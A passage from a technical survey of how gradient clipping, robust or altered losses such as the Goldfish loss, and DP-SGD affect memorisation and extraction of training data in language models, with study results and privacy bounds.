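A low cutoff can still be the better choice once noise is added. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, private regression was sometimes most accurate when it clipped many gradients, because the reduction in noise outweighed the added bias.

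### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability of one of two labels. It is a generalised linear model, so its prediction depends on the weights $\theta$ only through $x^\top\theta$. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, proved that clipping is equivalent to changing the loss in any convex model of this kind. The new loss follows the old one until its slope reaches $C/\|x\|$, then continues as a straight line. This works because a record's gradient always lies along $x$, so clipping only has to limit the slope of the loss.

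Private training then approaches the minimum of the altered loss, with an error proportional to

$$\frac{C\sqrt{\text{rank}}}{n\varepsilon},$$

where the rank is the number of independent directions among the inputs. The rank can't exceed the number of records $n$, however many weights the model has. For these models at least, noise in directions that the data never use does no harm. When Song and colleagues padded a dataset with useless features that were always zero, the accuracy of private logistic regression didn't fall.

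But the altered loss may have its minimum far from that of the original. The same researchers constructed a logistic regression problem, with gradients of length at most 1, in which clipping with $C$ below 0.25 leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (Avella Medina, Bradshaw and Loh, 2023) reports simulations in which clipping also biased the estimated coefficients of a logistic regression, and larger samples didn't remove the bias. Linear regression with symmetric errors didn't have this bias.

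The bias arises because clipping shortens one label's gradients more than the other's. Suppose an input has length 5, its label is 1 with probability 0.9, and the model correctly predicts 0.9. The gradient has length $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ for a record with label 1, and length 4.5 in the opposite direction for a record with label 0. On average these cancel, since $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.1 \times 4.5$. Clipping at $C = 1$ shortens only the label 0 gradient, so training pushes the prediction above 0.9. If the model can fit this input separately from others, the prediction settles at 0.978, and the predicted probability of label 0 falls from 10% to 2.2%.

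Avella Medina and colleagues avoid this with Mallows weights, which multiply each record's loss by

$$w(x) = \min\big(1,\; 2/\|x\|^2\big).$$

The weight depends on the input, not the label, so it shrinks both gradients in the example by the same factor and they still cancel. It also limits the gradient's length to $\sqrt2$, because the prediction error is at most 1 and $\|x\|\,w(x)$ is at most $\sqrt2$. Adding noise scaled to that limit gives a privacy guarantee without clipping. So for logistic regression, a robust loss can replace clipping and be more accurate.

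A language model trained with clipping may also become overconfident about common continuations, because clipping reduces the influence of surprising records the most. The effect on any one token is harder to predict because hundreds of tokens share one clipped gradient.

### Three or more classes

Clipping is not equivalent to changing the loss when there are more than two possible labels. Song and colleagues proved that in softmax regression, the extension of logistic regression to three or more classes, a record's clipped gradients are not the gradients of any single loss function. Their result also covers neural networks with common activation functions. Clipping the gradient for each class separately doesn't change this.

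This is because clipping preserves the gradient's direction, so a new loss whose gradient equals the clipped one would need the same contour lines as the original. Where clipping is active, the new loss would also have a gradient of length $C$ everywhere, like a hillside of constant steepness. Both conditions can hold there only if the original loss is equally steep all the way along each contour line.

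Clipping the gradient at the logits is equivalent to using a robust loss when there are two classes, but not when there are three. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the gradient's length also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. If the correct class has probability 0.5 and one wrong class has the other 0.5, the gradient at the logits has length 0.71. If two wrong classes have 0.25 each, the loss is the same but the length is 0.61.

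The last layer of a language model is a softmax regression over tens of thousands of tokens, so no choice of loss can reproduce DP-SGD's clipping exactly. Even so, Song and colleagues note that clipped training may reach a low value of the original loss in practice.

### A bounded loss gradient is not enough

A robust loss could replace clipping without imitating it if it limited the length of every per-example gradient with respect to the weights, as DP-SGD requires. The ordinary loss limits the gradient with respect to one token's logits to a length of at most $\sqrt2$, but this does not provide the limit DP-SGD needs.

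The weight gradient also grows with the norm of a layer's input. If the vector entering the last layer has 4,096 entries of typical size 1, its norm is 64, and one token's weight gradient there can reach about 90. The gradient can be larger still in earlier layers. Lowering the limit at the logits from $\sqrt2$ to, say, 0.5 reduces all these gradients in proportion but leaves them without a known maximum.

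*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for guaranteeing a maximum gradient size. The gradient at the logits must be bounded, as it is for the usual loss. The inputs must have bounded length, and each layer must have a known limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. The software enforces the layer limits by adjusting the weights after each step, without weakening the privacy guarantee. It can then calculate the largest possible gradient in advance and scale the noise to it.

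Each layer's amplification limit has to be close to 1. If each of 48 layers can amplify a change by a factor of 1.1, the whole network can amplify it by a factor of about 97, and the noise has to grow to match. If each layer shrinks changes to 0.9 of their size, less than 1% of the signal gets through and the network barely learns.

Béthune and colleagues compared networks built this way with DP-SGD on nine tabular datasets. The two methods scored within about one point of each other on seven. Their method did 7.8 points worse on one of the other two and 8.3 points better on the smallest, which had 1,187 records. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) similarly limits the weights of feed-forward networks instead of the gradients.

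These methods would be difficult to apply to private fine-tuning. An existing pretrained model doesn't satisfy the limits, and forcing its weights to satisfy them could destroy much of what it has learned. The noise also has to cover the largest possible gradient, even late in training when real gradients are much shorter. To reduce this gap, Béthune and colleagues suggest clipping the gradient at the logits, which brings back a threshold but takes less compute than the usual clipping.

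### Generalised cross-entropy

Changing the loss also changes which tokens the model learns from. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss for data with unreliable labels, is an example. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, the loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual $-\log p$. Differentiating it gives the usual gradient multiplied by $p^q$. At $q = 0.7$ and $p = 0.001$, the factor is about 0.008.

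The table gives the size of the derivative with respect to the correct token's logit, which is $1 - p$ for the usual loss.

| Probability of the correct token | Usual loss | Generalised cross-entropy, $q = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.00006 |

Under generalised cross-entropy, moderately difficult tokens produce the largest gradients on their logits, and very surprising tokens produce almost none. Clipping instead multiplies a record's whole gradient by one number, which leaves the balance between its tokens unchanged. Suppose a record has one token at $p = 0.5$ and another at $p = 0.001$. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the less probable token's gradient on its logit is twice as large as the other's, both before and after clipping. Under generalised cross-entropy, it is about 1/39 as large.

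This is a poor match for the privacy problem. A drug name or technical term that the model ought to learn may start at $p = 0.001$ and be almost ignored. A digit in a phone number typically starts at about $p = 0.1$, where the factor is 0.2. The model learns the digit more slowly at first, but the factor rises towards 1 as the digit becomes more likely, so the model can still memorise it with enough repetition.

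Low clipping thresholds, which work well in private fine-tuning, would also cancel part of the robust loss's effect. Suppose a classification record has a single label with $p = 0.001$ and a cross-entropy gradient of length 40. Generalised cross-entropy reduces the length to 0.32. Clipping with $C = 0.1$ then shortens both gradients to 0.1, and since they point the same way, the two losses give the same update. In longer texts, the robust loss would still change the relative weight of the tokens, but the whole record would have as much influence as before.

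### Dropping the hardest records

Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto proposed in 2020, drops the records with the highest loss from each batch. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues tested it on small four-layer models. They planted two kinds of artificial sequence in the training data. "Noise" sequences had some tokens altered at random, and "backdoor" sequences had a trigger followed by one repeated token. The researchers measured how many of these sequences each model completed exactly.

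| Model and planted sequences | Memorised, usual training | Memorised, loss truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, noise | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| Number sequences, backdoors | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Wikipedia text, noise | 13.1% | 12.9% |
| Wikipedia text, backdoors | 100% | 13.6% |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that loss truncation doesn't substantially prevent memorisation in language models. The last row seems inconsistent with this, but it may contain an error. Another method in the same comparison has almost identical results for noise and backdoors on Wikipedia text (16.5% memorised for both, with the same prediction error), which would be surprising for such different kinds of sequence.

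Truncation will probably work inconsistently. Models learn backdoors quickly, so the loss on backdoored sequences soon falls too low for truncation to drop them. A secret in a long, predictable document may never raise the average loss enough for truncation to drop the document.

### The Goldfish loss

The Goldfish loss leaves out individual tokens instead of whole records, and it chooses them without regard to how well the model predicts them. It is therefore not a robust loss in the usual sense. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, average the loss over the remaining tokens only:

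$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $G_i$ is 0 for about one token in $k$ and 1 for the others, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens kept. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it never practises predicting them. When it tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess usually sends it off course.

A passage that appears many times must have the same gaps each time, or the model will eventually learn all of it. The method therefore decides whether to omit a token by applying a hash, a fixed scrambling function, to the tokens just before it (13 in the main design).

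The protection is stronger for longer passages. Hans and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts memorised tokens with probability 0.999 and tokens omitted from the loss with probability 0.95. With the usual loss, it reproduces 256 tokens correctly 77% of the time. Omitting one token in three lowers this to about 1%. For 16 tokens, the rate falls only from 98% to 75%.

In their most severe test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model 100 times over on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with the usual loss and none with the Goldfish loss at $k = 4$. Later work found similar effects in other models:

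- *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model and omitted only about 2% of tokens. After 128 exposures to a text, the standard model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most test passages, and the Goldfish model stayed below 0.4.
- *Democratizing AI* (2025) omitted half the tokens while training models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Exact recitation fell to about the level for text the models hadn't been trained on in the experiment. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorised some of the omitted tokens during pretraining.

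The cost is extra training. At $k = 4$, the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

Short secrets have much weaker protection than articles. If each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token and $k = 4$, the chance that no digit is omitted is about 6%. Usually two or three are, and an attacker can try the possible values for each gap. The correct value should stand out, because the model learned to predict the later digits from it. Hans and colleagues tested a search of this kind on long passages, following 30 candidate continuations at once. The model with $k = 3$ resisted it, but the search recovered more text at larger $k$.

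Membership inference also still worked with the Goldfish loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack that flags texts with unusually low loss identified over 95% of the training documents with the usual loss and less than 10% with the Goldfish loss at $k = 3$ or 4. A stronger attack, which also accounts for how well each text compresses, still identified well over 60% with the Goldfish loss.

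### Using an altered loss with DP-SGD

Loss truncation and the Goldfish loss provide no formal privacy guarantee, because neither adds calibrated noise or limits how far one record can move the weights. Hans and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, the Goldfish loss. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) still describes fine-tuning as a choice between altered losses, which reduce memorisation without formal bounds, and differential privacy, which has bounds but often makes the model less useful.

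In principle, an engineer could use a robust loss together with clipping, because DP-SGD's guarantee depends on clipping and noise and holds for any loss computed from one record at a time. The Goldfish loss meets this condition, since the tokens it skips depend only on the record's own text. Loss truncation may not meet it, because if it drops the tenth of each batch with the highest loss, adding one record can change whether another is dropped. The ranking in discriminative clipping has the same flaw.

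The Goldfish loss could help most with text that appears in many records, where DP-SGD is weakest. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee for all the copies together weakens with each added copy, while the Goldfish loss skips the same tokens in every copy as long as the preceding tokens match. None of the language-model experiments described in this section combined an altered loss with DP-SGD, so they don't show whether the combination leaks less than DP-SGD alone at the same epsilon.

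### From robustness to privacy

Robustness and privacy are closely related in theory because both limit how much a few records can change the result. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, explain that privacy is stricter because it requires stability on every possible dataset, not only on typical data. Robustness also allows small changes that can reveal whether someone's record was included. For example, if adding a person's record always moved a published median from 41.2 to 41.3, anyone who knew the other records could tell that the person was included.

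They also show how to turn any robust method into a private one. For each possible answer $t$, count the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust method output $t$. Then choose an answer at random, with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\varepsilon \cdot \text{count}(t)/2}.$$

Suppose the median age in a dataset is 41, and making it 60 would require changing 20 records. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the procedure is about 0.005% as likely to output 60 as 41. Changing one person's record changes any such count by at most one, so the guarantee has $\delta = 0$.

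When the answer is only a few numbers, this conversion is nearly optimal. The best private method then has about the same error as the best method that withstands corruption of roughly $1/\varepsilon$ records. With $d$ numbers to estimate, the robust method must withstand corruption of about a fraction $d/(n\varepsilon)$ of the records, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million LoRA weights, 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 8$, that fraction is 12.5, which exceeds the whole dataset, so the theorem gives no useful result. The procedure would also have to search through altered datasets to find each count. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou leave open whether an efficient conversion exists for robust methods in general.

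## Does clipping without noise reduce extraction?

Clipping without noise usually makes text that appears only a few times in the training data harder to extract, mainly by raising the number of copies needed before a model reproduces it. In the most direct test on language models, clipping cut the extraction rate for secrets that appeared ten times from 64% to 2% in one model, but that model still reproduced every secret that appeared fifty times. Clipping alone gives no formal privacy guarantee, even for text that appears once.

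### What the threshold limits

In clipping-only training, a record adds a vector of length at most $C$ to the summed gradient each time it enters a batch. This limits how much an outlier with a large gradient can influence the update, as in the earlier batch of three records. A secret that appears once is often such an outlier, so clipping should make it harder to memorise.

But the limit applies to each appearance separately. With plain gradient steps, a secret with $k$ copies and $E$ passes through the data can directly move the weights by up to

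$$\frac{\eta\,k\,E\,C}{B}.$$

Over three epochs, a secret that appears once can contribute at most $3C$ to the gradient sums, and one that appears fifty times can contribute at most $150C$. The secret's effect on training can be larger than these limits suggest, because each change to the weights also alters the gradients of later records.

Clipping also doesn't change the gradient's direction, so each clipped step still makes the secret more likely. Suppose a model memorises a phone number once its record has contributed a total length of 100 in one direction, and the record's gradient has length 40 until then. Without clipping, the model memorises the number after three appearances. With $C = 1$, it needs 100, so three epochs are too few if the data contains one copy of the record but enough if it contains 34. The example simplifies real training, but it shows why we would expect clipping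 to delay memorisation more than prevent it.

The protection can also weaken during training. Once a model predicts ordinary records well, their gradients may shrink to a length of, say, 0.1, while the gradient of a secret it hasn't yet learned is still clipped to length 1. The secret then contributes ten times as much to the update as an ordinary record. A threshold below 0.1 would make their contributions equal in size.

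Because Adam rescales its steps, any protection there has to come mostly from reducing the secret's influence relative to other records.

### A theory of memorising rare records

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse this build-up in a two-layer image classifier. Each artificial record contains a pattern shared by its whole class and a pattern $\xi$ of its own. They measure memorisation by how closely the network's weights align with $\xi$. After $T$ steps, up to constants, this alignment is at least

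$$\frac{\eta\Lambda}{n\sqrt m}\,\|\xi\|^2\sum_{t<T}(1 - P_t)\;-\;\eta\,\sigma_n\,a,$$

where $P_t$ is the probability the model gives the correct class at step $t$, $n$ is the number of records, $m$ is the number of filters per class, $\sigma_n$ is the size of the added noise, and $a$ is the typical size of the individual patterns. The factor $\Lambda$ is proportional to $C$.

The first term grows at every step until the model assigns the answer a probability of 1. Halving $C$ halves each step's contribution, but more steps can make up the difference. The second term comes from the noise, so it is zero in clipping-only training.

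This is a lower bound on how much clipped training memorises, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that the network memorises less. $\Lambda$ also multiplies the rate at which the network learns the shared pattern, so clipping slows useful learning too. In this theory noise, unlike clipping, affects memorisation and useful learning differently. Its effect on rare records grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions, but its effect on the shared pattern doesn't.

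Compared with ordinary training, DP-SGD lost more accuracy on unusual images than on typical ones in tests on handwritten digits and small photographs with $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 8$. DP-SGD both clips gradients and adds noise, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from clipping.

### Evidence from speech recognition

Much of the early evidence comes from speech recognition at Google. In *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, Huang, Chien and colleagues (2022) studied a recogniser that uses a separate language model to choose between similar-sounding words. They trained this 70-million-parameter language model on transcripts of about 300 million utterances, plus canaries made of six random letters. They trained a comparison model with different random letters in the same format. They then played synthetic speech of the original canaries to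 a recogniser using each model. If the recogniser made fewer mistakes with the model trained on those canaries, that model had probably memorised them.

They repeated this at seven thresholds. The table gives results for canaries that appeared once.

| Threshold | Canary errors relative to comparison model | Errors on ordinary voice searches |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (no gradients clipped) | −15.5% | 6.26% |
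| 16 | −10.4% | 6.30% |
| 8 | −8.0% | 6.22% |
| 4 | −5.3% | 6.29% |
| 2 | −6.4% | 6.29% |
| 1 | −6.3% | 6.23% |
| 0.5 (99% clipped) | −3.6% | 6.28% |

Clipping removed most of the signal of memorisation and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. The small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance, since the same calculation gives −12.6% for another unclipped model of the same size in the paper. The model used Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales steps much as Adam does, so a lower threshold did not simply act as a lower learning rate. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence for the argument about relative influence.

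Clipping did little to reduce the extraction of canaries with 16 or 32 copies. Huang and colleagues also tried to identify which strings were in the training data. Without clipping, their success rate levelled off at 16 copies, where they identified nearly 70% of the canaries. With $C = 1$, it didn't level off until 32 copies.

The two ends of the table also give rare evidence about the tail of the gradient lengths. At least 99% of the gradients were longer than 0.5, and none were longer than 32. A Pareto tail with $p = 1.5$ that started at 0.5 would put about one gradient in 500 above 32. If "none" is exactly true, this model's gradients had a much lighter tail than that. The records were short utterances, though, and gradients from longer documents may behave differently.

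Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, tested clipping on the speech recogniser itself. Each canary was a recording of seven random words spoken at four times normal speed, which the models couldn't transcribe without having trained on it. They calculated exposure by comparing the transcription errors on each canary with those on 20,000 similar recordings, so the maximum possible exposure was about 14.3. Without clipping, a 600-million-parameter model almost always reached this maximum for canaries that appeared 16 times in the training data. Per-example clipping reduced exposure to about 1, the typical value for an unseen string, at every number of copies tested.

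With clipping, the word error rate rose from 4.44% to 4.95% in a model with 300 million parameters, a relative increase of 11.5%, and from 4.00% to 4.09% in the larger one. Training ran 30% and 53% slower, respectively. The smaller model may therefore have memorised less partly because it learned less overall, but this explanation is weaker for the larger model.

Because of the slowdown, the same researchers tried clipping the average gradient of the four recordings on each processor. This took almost no extra time but protected heavily repeated canaries less well. Wang, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* with a threshold of 2.5, which they chose for its accuracy on a smaller model. Average exposure for canaries with eight copies fell from 13.2 to 1.5. The word error rate on the harder of two test sets also fell,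 from 3.99% to 3.80%.

Clipping reduced errors on most of the rare-word test sets as well. This need not conflict with the theory that private training hinders the learning of rare records, because a rare word can still appear in many recordings, whose gradients add up even when clipped, while a canary appears only in its own copies.

A recogniser with exposure near 1 may still have retained something about the canaries. In the follow-up, the clipped model produced empty transcripts for canaries with up to four copies, and an empty transcript gets the same score whether the model has learned a little about the canary or nothing. None of these speech experiments tested whether someone could make a model output a secret they didn't already have.

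### A very low threshold can act as a lower learning rate

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) tested recitation of training data in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on medical questions mixed with real clinical notes, and repeated 30% of the notes ten times. They then gave the model the start of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens closely matched the original.

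They tried 15 thresholds from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ and concluded that clipping alone can reduce memorisation. At $C = 10^{-4}$, 9% of the repeated notes were memorised, compared with 42% at $C = 1$, and accuracy on medical questions was slightly higher. For notes that appeared once, the share fell only from 2.7% to 1.9%.

However, the result probably has little to do with outliers. Bossy and colleagues don't say that they clipped each record's gradient separately. They call 1.0 the default threshold, and the Hugging Face software they used clips the averaged batch gradient by default. Clipping the average doesn't limit one record's share of the update.

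A simpler explanation is that Adam's steps shrink once the gradient's entries are as small as the constant in Adam's denominator, which was $10^{-8}$ here. The LoRA update had 24.8 million weights, so a gradient of length $C$ has a typical entry of about $C/5{,}000$. The third column of the table estimates the size of each step relative to an ordinary Adam step.

| Threshold | Typical gradient entry | Estimated step size | Repeated notes memorised | Accuracy |
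|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 100% | 42% | 52.0% |
| $10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 95% | 34% | 51.9% |
| $10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 67% | 9% | 53.6% |
| $10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 17% | 1% | 49.1% |
| $10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.2% | 0.1% | 37.7% |

Memorisation falls sharply at about the clipping threshold where the update steps begin to shrink, so a lower learning rate should have much the same effect. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that models trained with lower learning rates memorised less even at the same training loss, which would explain how memorisation could fall without accuracy falling.

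They also tested gradient clipping, as one of many ordinary regularisers, on student essays containing personal details and on clinical cases. Like most of the others, it barely changed memorisation unless it also made the model worse at its task. Their explanation is that a gradient can be large because a useful pattern is hard to learn, so its length is a poor guide to what the model is memorising. If they clipped the averaged gradient, as is usual for regularisation, the result is weak evidence about per-example clipping.

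### Repeated email addresses and phone numbers

The most direct evidence comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four language models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of news classification, logical inference and finding personal details in text. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers as canaries, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times.

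The researchers trained each model in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning, per-example clipping with $C = 1$, and DP-SGD with the same threshold at $\varepsilon = 5$. The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs were the same in all three. They then prompted each trained model with the text before each canary and checked whether its most likely output contained the address or number. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

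| Model | Training | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| | Clipping only | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| | Clipping only | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ordinary | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| | Clipping only | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
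| VaultGemma-1B | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| | Clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |

Across all models, seeds and copy counts, 2,231 of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, 1,382 with clipping only, and none with DP-SGD.

For the first two models, clipping mainly raised the number of copies needed for canaries to leak at a given rate. Gemma-2-2B leaked about as much with clipping at ten copies as it did without clipping at five. LLaMA needed nearly three times as many copies with clipping to reach the same rate as without it. This would follow from the influence argument if the canaries' gradients were typically a few times longer than the threshold, but Noor and colleagues didn't report gradient lengths.

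A moderate change in memorisation can produce a large change in extraction, because the model has to get every token of the secret right. With clipping, LLaMA's average gap in loss between canaries in the training data and similar unseen ones fell from 0.36 to 0.21, while extraction at ten copies per canary fell by a factor of about 30.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about secrets that appear once, where the case for clipping is strongest. Only Gemma-2-2B leaked any of these after ordinary fine-tuning, and clipping reduced its rate from 0.8% to zero. For secrets that appeared twice, clipping reduced the rate from 9.1% to 0.4%.

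#### Why did Gemma-3 leak more with clipping?

With 50 copies of each canary in the training data, clipping raised extraction from Gemma-3-1B by about 22 percentage points. The increase was similar when the researchers sampled ten outputs for each canary instead of taking the most likely one.

One possible explanation is that clipping helped this model learn everything faster. Its accuracy on MNLI, a logical inference test with three possible answers, was 78.3% with clipping and 74.6% without. A few very long gradients can inflate Adam's estimate of the usual gradient size, which makes its next steps smaller. Clipping prevents this, so the model may take larger steps toward learning patterns that appear often, including a phone number with 50 copies. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. VaultGemma's accuracy rose even more with clipping, from 54.1% to 63.9%, but its extraction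 rate at 50 copies hardly changed.

#### Did the private models just learn less?

Clipping alone didn't make the models noticeably worse at their tasks, so failed training doesn't explain the drop in extraction from LLaMA and Gemma-2-2B. It could explain lower extraction under DP-SGD, because a model that has learned very little of its task probably hasn't memorised many phone numbers either. LLaMA's accuracy on MNLI was 0.807 with clipping only and 0.474 with DP-SGD. VaultGemma's accuracy with DP-SGD was 0.324, about what random guessing would achieve.

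The shared settings put DP-SGD at a disadvantage, because a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ resemble the small batches and low learning rates that worked badly in Li and co-authors' private fine-tuning experiments.

A second experiment by Noor and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They tuned the settings for accuracy, separately for each model and training method. Gemma-2-2B then reached 79.2% on MNLI with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$, compared with 87.2% without privacy, and it found personal details in text nearly as well as the non-private model. It still leaked no canaries with 1, 10 or 50 copies, while the non-private model leaked 97.5% of those with 50. Poor learning therefore can't fully explain the lack of leakage. But the experiment had no clipping-only version, so it can't separate the effect of noise from that of clipping in well-tuned models.

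The total of 9,600 attempts also makes the zero extraction rate look more precise than it is, because more than three quarters of those attempts failed even after ordinary fine-tuning. The hardest test for DP-SGD is the 960 attempts on canaries with 50 copies. If those attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 0.3% for these canaries.

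#### One threshold and one learning rate

The results for clipping depend on training settings that the main experiment didn't vary. With ten copies of each canary, non-private VaultGemma leaked 0% in the main experiment and 95.8% with the separately chosen settings. This difference is larger than any effect of clipping in the table. Clipping might help more or less at a learning rate that engineers would choose for the model.

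Without gradient lengths, we also can't tell whether $C = 1$ clipped nearly every record or only a few, and the share probably differed between the four models. A much lower threshold might have delayed extraction further, especially late in training. Huang and colleagues varied the threshold, but for a different kind of model and without testing extraction. Apart from the two clipping rates that Huang and colleagues report, none of the studies measured how heavy-tailed the gradients were, so they can't show whether clipping works better when the tails are heavier.

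The mix of canaries may also affect extraction rates. Noor and colleagues put canaries with all six copy counts in the same training set. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that canaries with two or four copies had higher exposure when other canaries in the training set had up to 64 copies. If training on frequent canaries makes a model better at recalling secrets in that format, extraction rates for rarer ones may be higher than in a dataset without such repetition. Clipping could then protect rare secrets partly by slowing what the model learns from the frequent ones.

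### Ordinary records and the worst case

Average results can be misleading, as tests of membership inference show. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), clipping without noise made an attack on CIFAR-10 image classifiers considerably less successful. But *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) concluded from experiments on the same dataset that clipping alone provides no privacy. The experiments compared 1,000 models trained with one chosen canary to 1,000 trained without it, all using clipping but no noise.

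The two results are compatible. The first attack targeted ordinary training images, while the second experiment tested how much a worst-case record could leak. A clipped gradient still changes the weights, and without noise nothing hides that change. Someone who knew the other records and the batch order could train the model with and without the record and see which version matched the trained model. The change might be far too small to make a model reproduce any training data, so clipping can prevent extraction in practice even if an attacker could still tell that a record was used.

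*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares clipping-only training with training at a noise multiplier of $1/256$ for Gemma 3 1B with LoRA. The clipping-only model was about as useful as one trained without privacy. Adding this tiny amount of noise sharply reduced the membership signal. Except for some synthetic canaries, the signal fell below the researchers' level of concern, where an attacker correctly identifies 75% of training records while wrongly flagging 25% of other records.

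As with VaultGemma, the noise was much smaller along any one direction than in total. The formal guarantee was practically worthless. The bound for this amount of noise was 9,300, on a scale where the researchers' level of concern is 1.35.

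## What does a privacy guarantee promise against extraction?

Unlike clipping alone, DP-SGD guarantees before training starts that the chance of extracting a secret will stay below a certain limit. The limit depends on the privacy budget, how easily someone could guess the secret without the model, and how many records contain it. It is very low for a long random number in a single record and much higher for a short code. Repeating the secret in a few records can raise the limit so far that it no longer guarantees anything.

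### The basic bound

Suppose one training record contains a secret $z$, such as a door code, and an attacker with access to the trained model makes one guess at it. Let $\kappa$ be the baseline guess probability, the chance that the best guess made without access to the model is right.

Now imagine a second model trained on the same data without that record. For any particular secret $z$, differential privacy guarantees that

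$$\Pr[\text{guess} = z \text{, trained with the record}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{guess} = z \text{, trained without it}] + \delta.$$

The guarantee covers this event because the guess depends on the record only through the trained model. The second model contains no information about the secret, so a guess based on it is right with probability at most $\kappa$, averaged over the possible secrets. Therefore

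$$\Pr[\text{extraction}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta.$$

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proved the version with $\delta = 0$. The result also covers approximate recovery, as long as near misses count as correct guesses in $\kappa$.

The clipping threshold $C$ doesn't appear in this bound because $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\kappa$ don't depend on it. Training with clipping but no added noise has no finite $\varepsilon$, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

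The bound holds against the same well-informed attacker as the privacy guarantee does, no matter how many times they prompt the model, because only their final guesses count. If the attacker makes $m$ guesses, $\kappa$ becomes the chance that the best list of $m$ candidates includes the secret.

At $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981. A random four-digit code has $\kappa = 1/10{,}000$, so the bound is about 0.30. For nine random digits, $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$ is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and adding $\delta$ brings the bound to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$. A longer number could not lower the bound below $\delta$, which is $10^{-5}$. If 10,000 records each contained a different nine-digit number, an attacker with one guess at each would extract at most 0.13 of them on average.

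People rarely choose secrets at random, which raises $\kappa$. If one person in ten used the code 1234, $\kappa$ would be 0.1 and the bound at $\varepsilon = 8$ would exceed 1. Even at $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound would allow a 27% chance of extraction, compared with 10% for an attacker who ignored the model and guessed 1234.

### When a secret appears in several records

The bound assumes that removing one record removes the secret. If $k$ records contain it, all $k$ have to go, and the guarantee for the group is weaker. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, use the standard conversion, which replaces $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with

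$$\delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

For nine random digits, starting from $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives:

| Records containing the number | Group epsilon | Group delta | Bound on extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.00001 | 0.000013 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 24 | above 1 | none |

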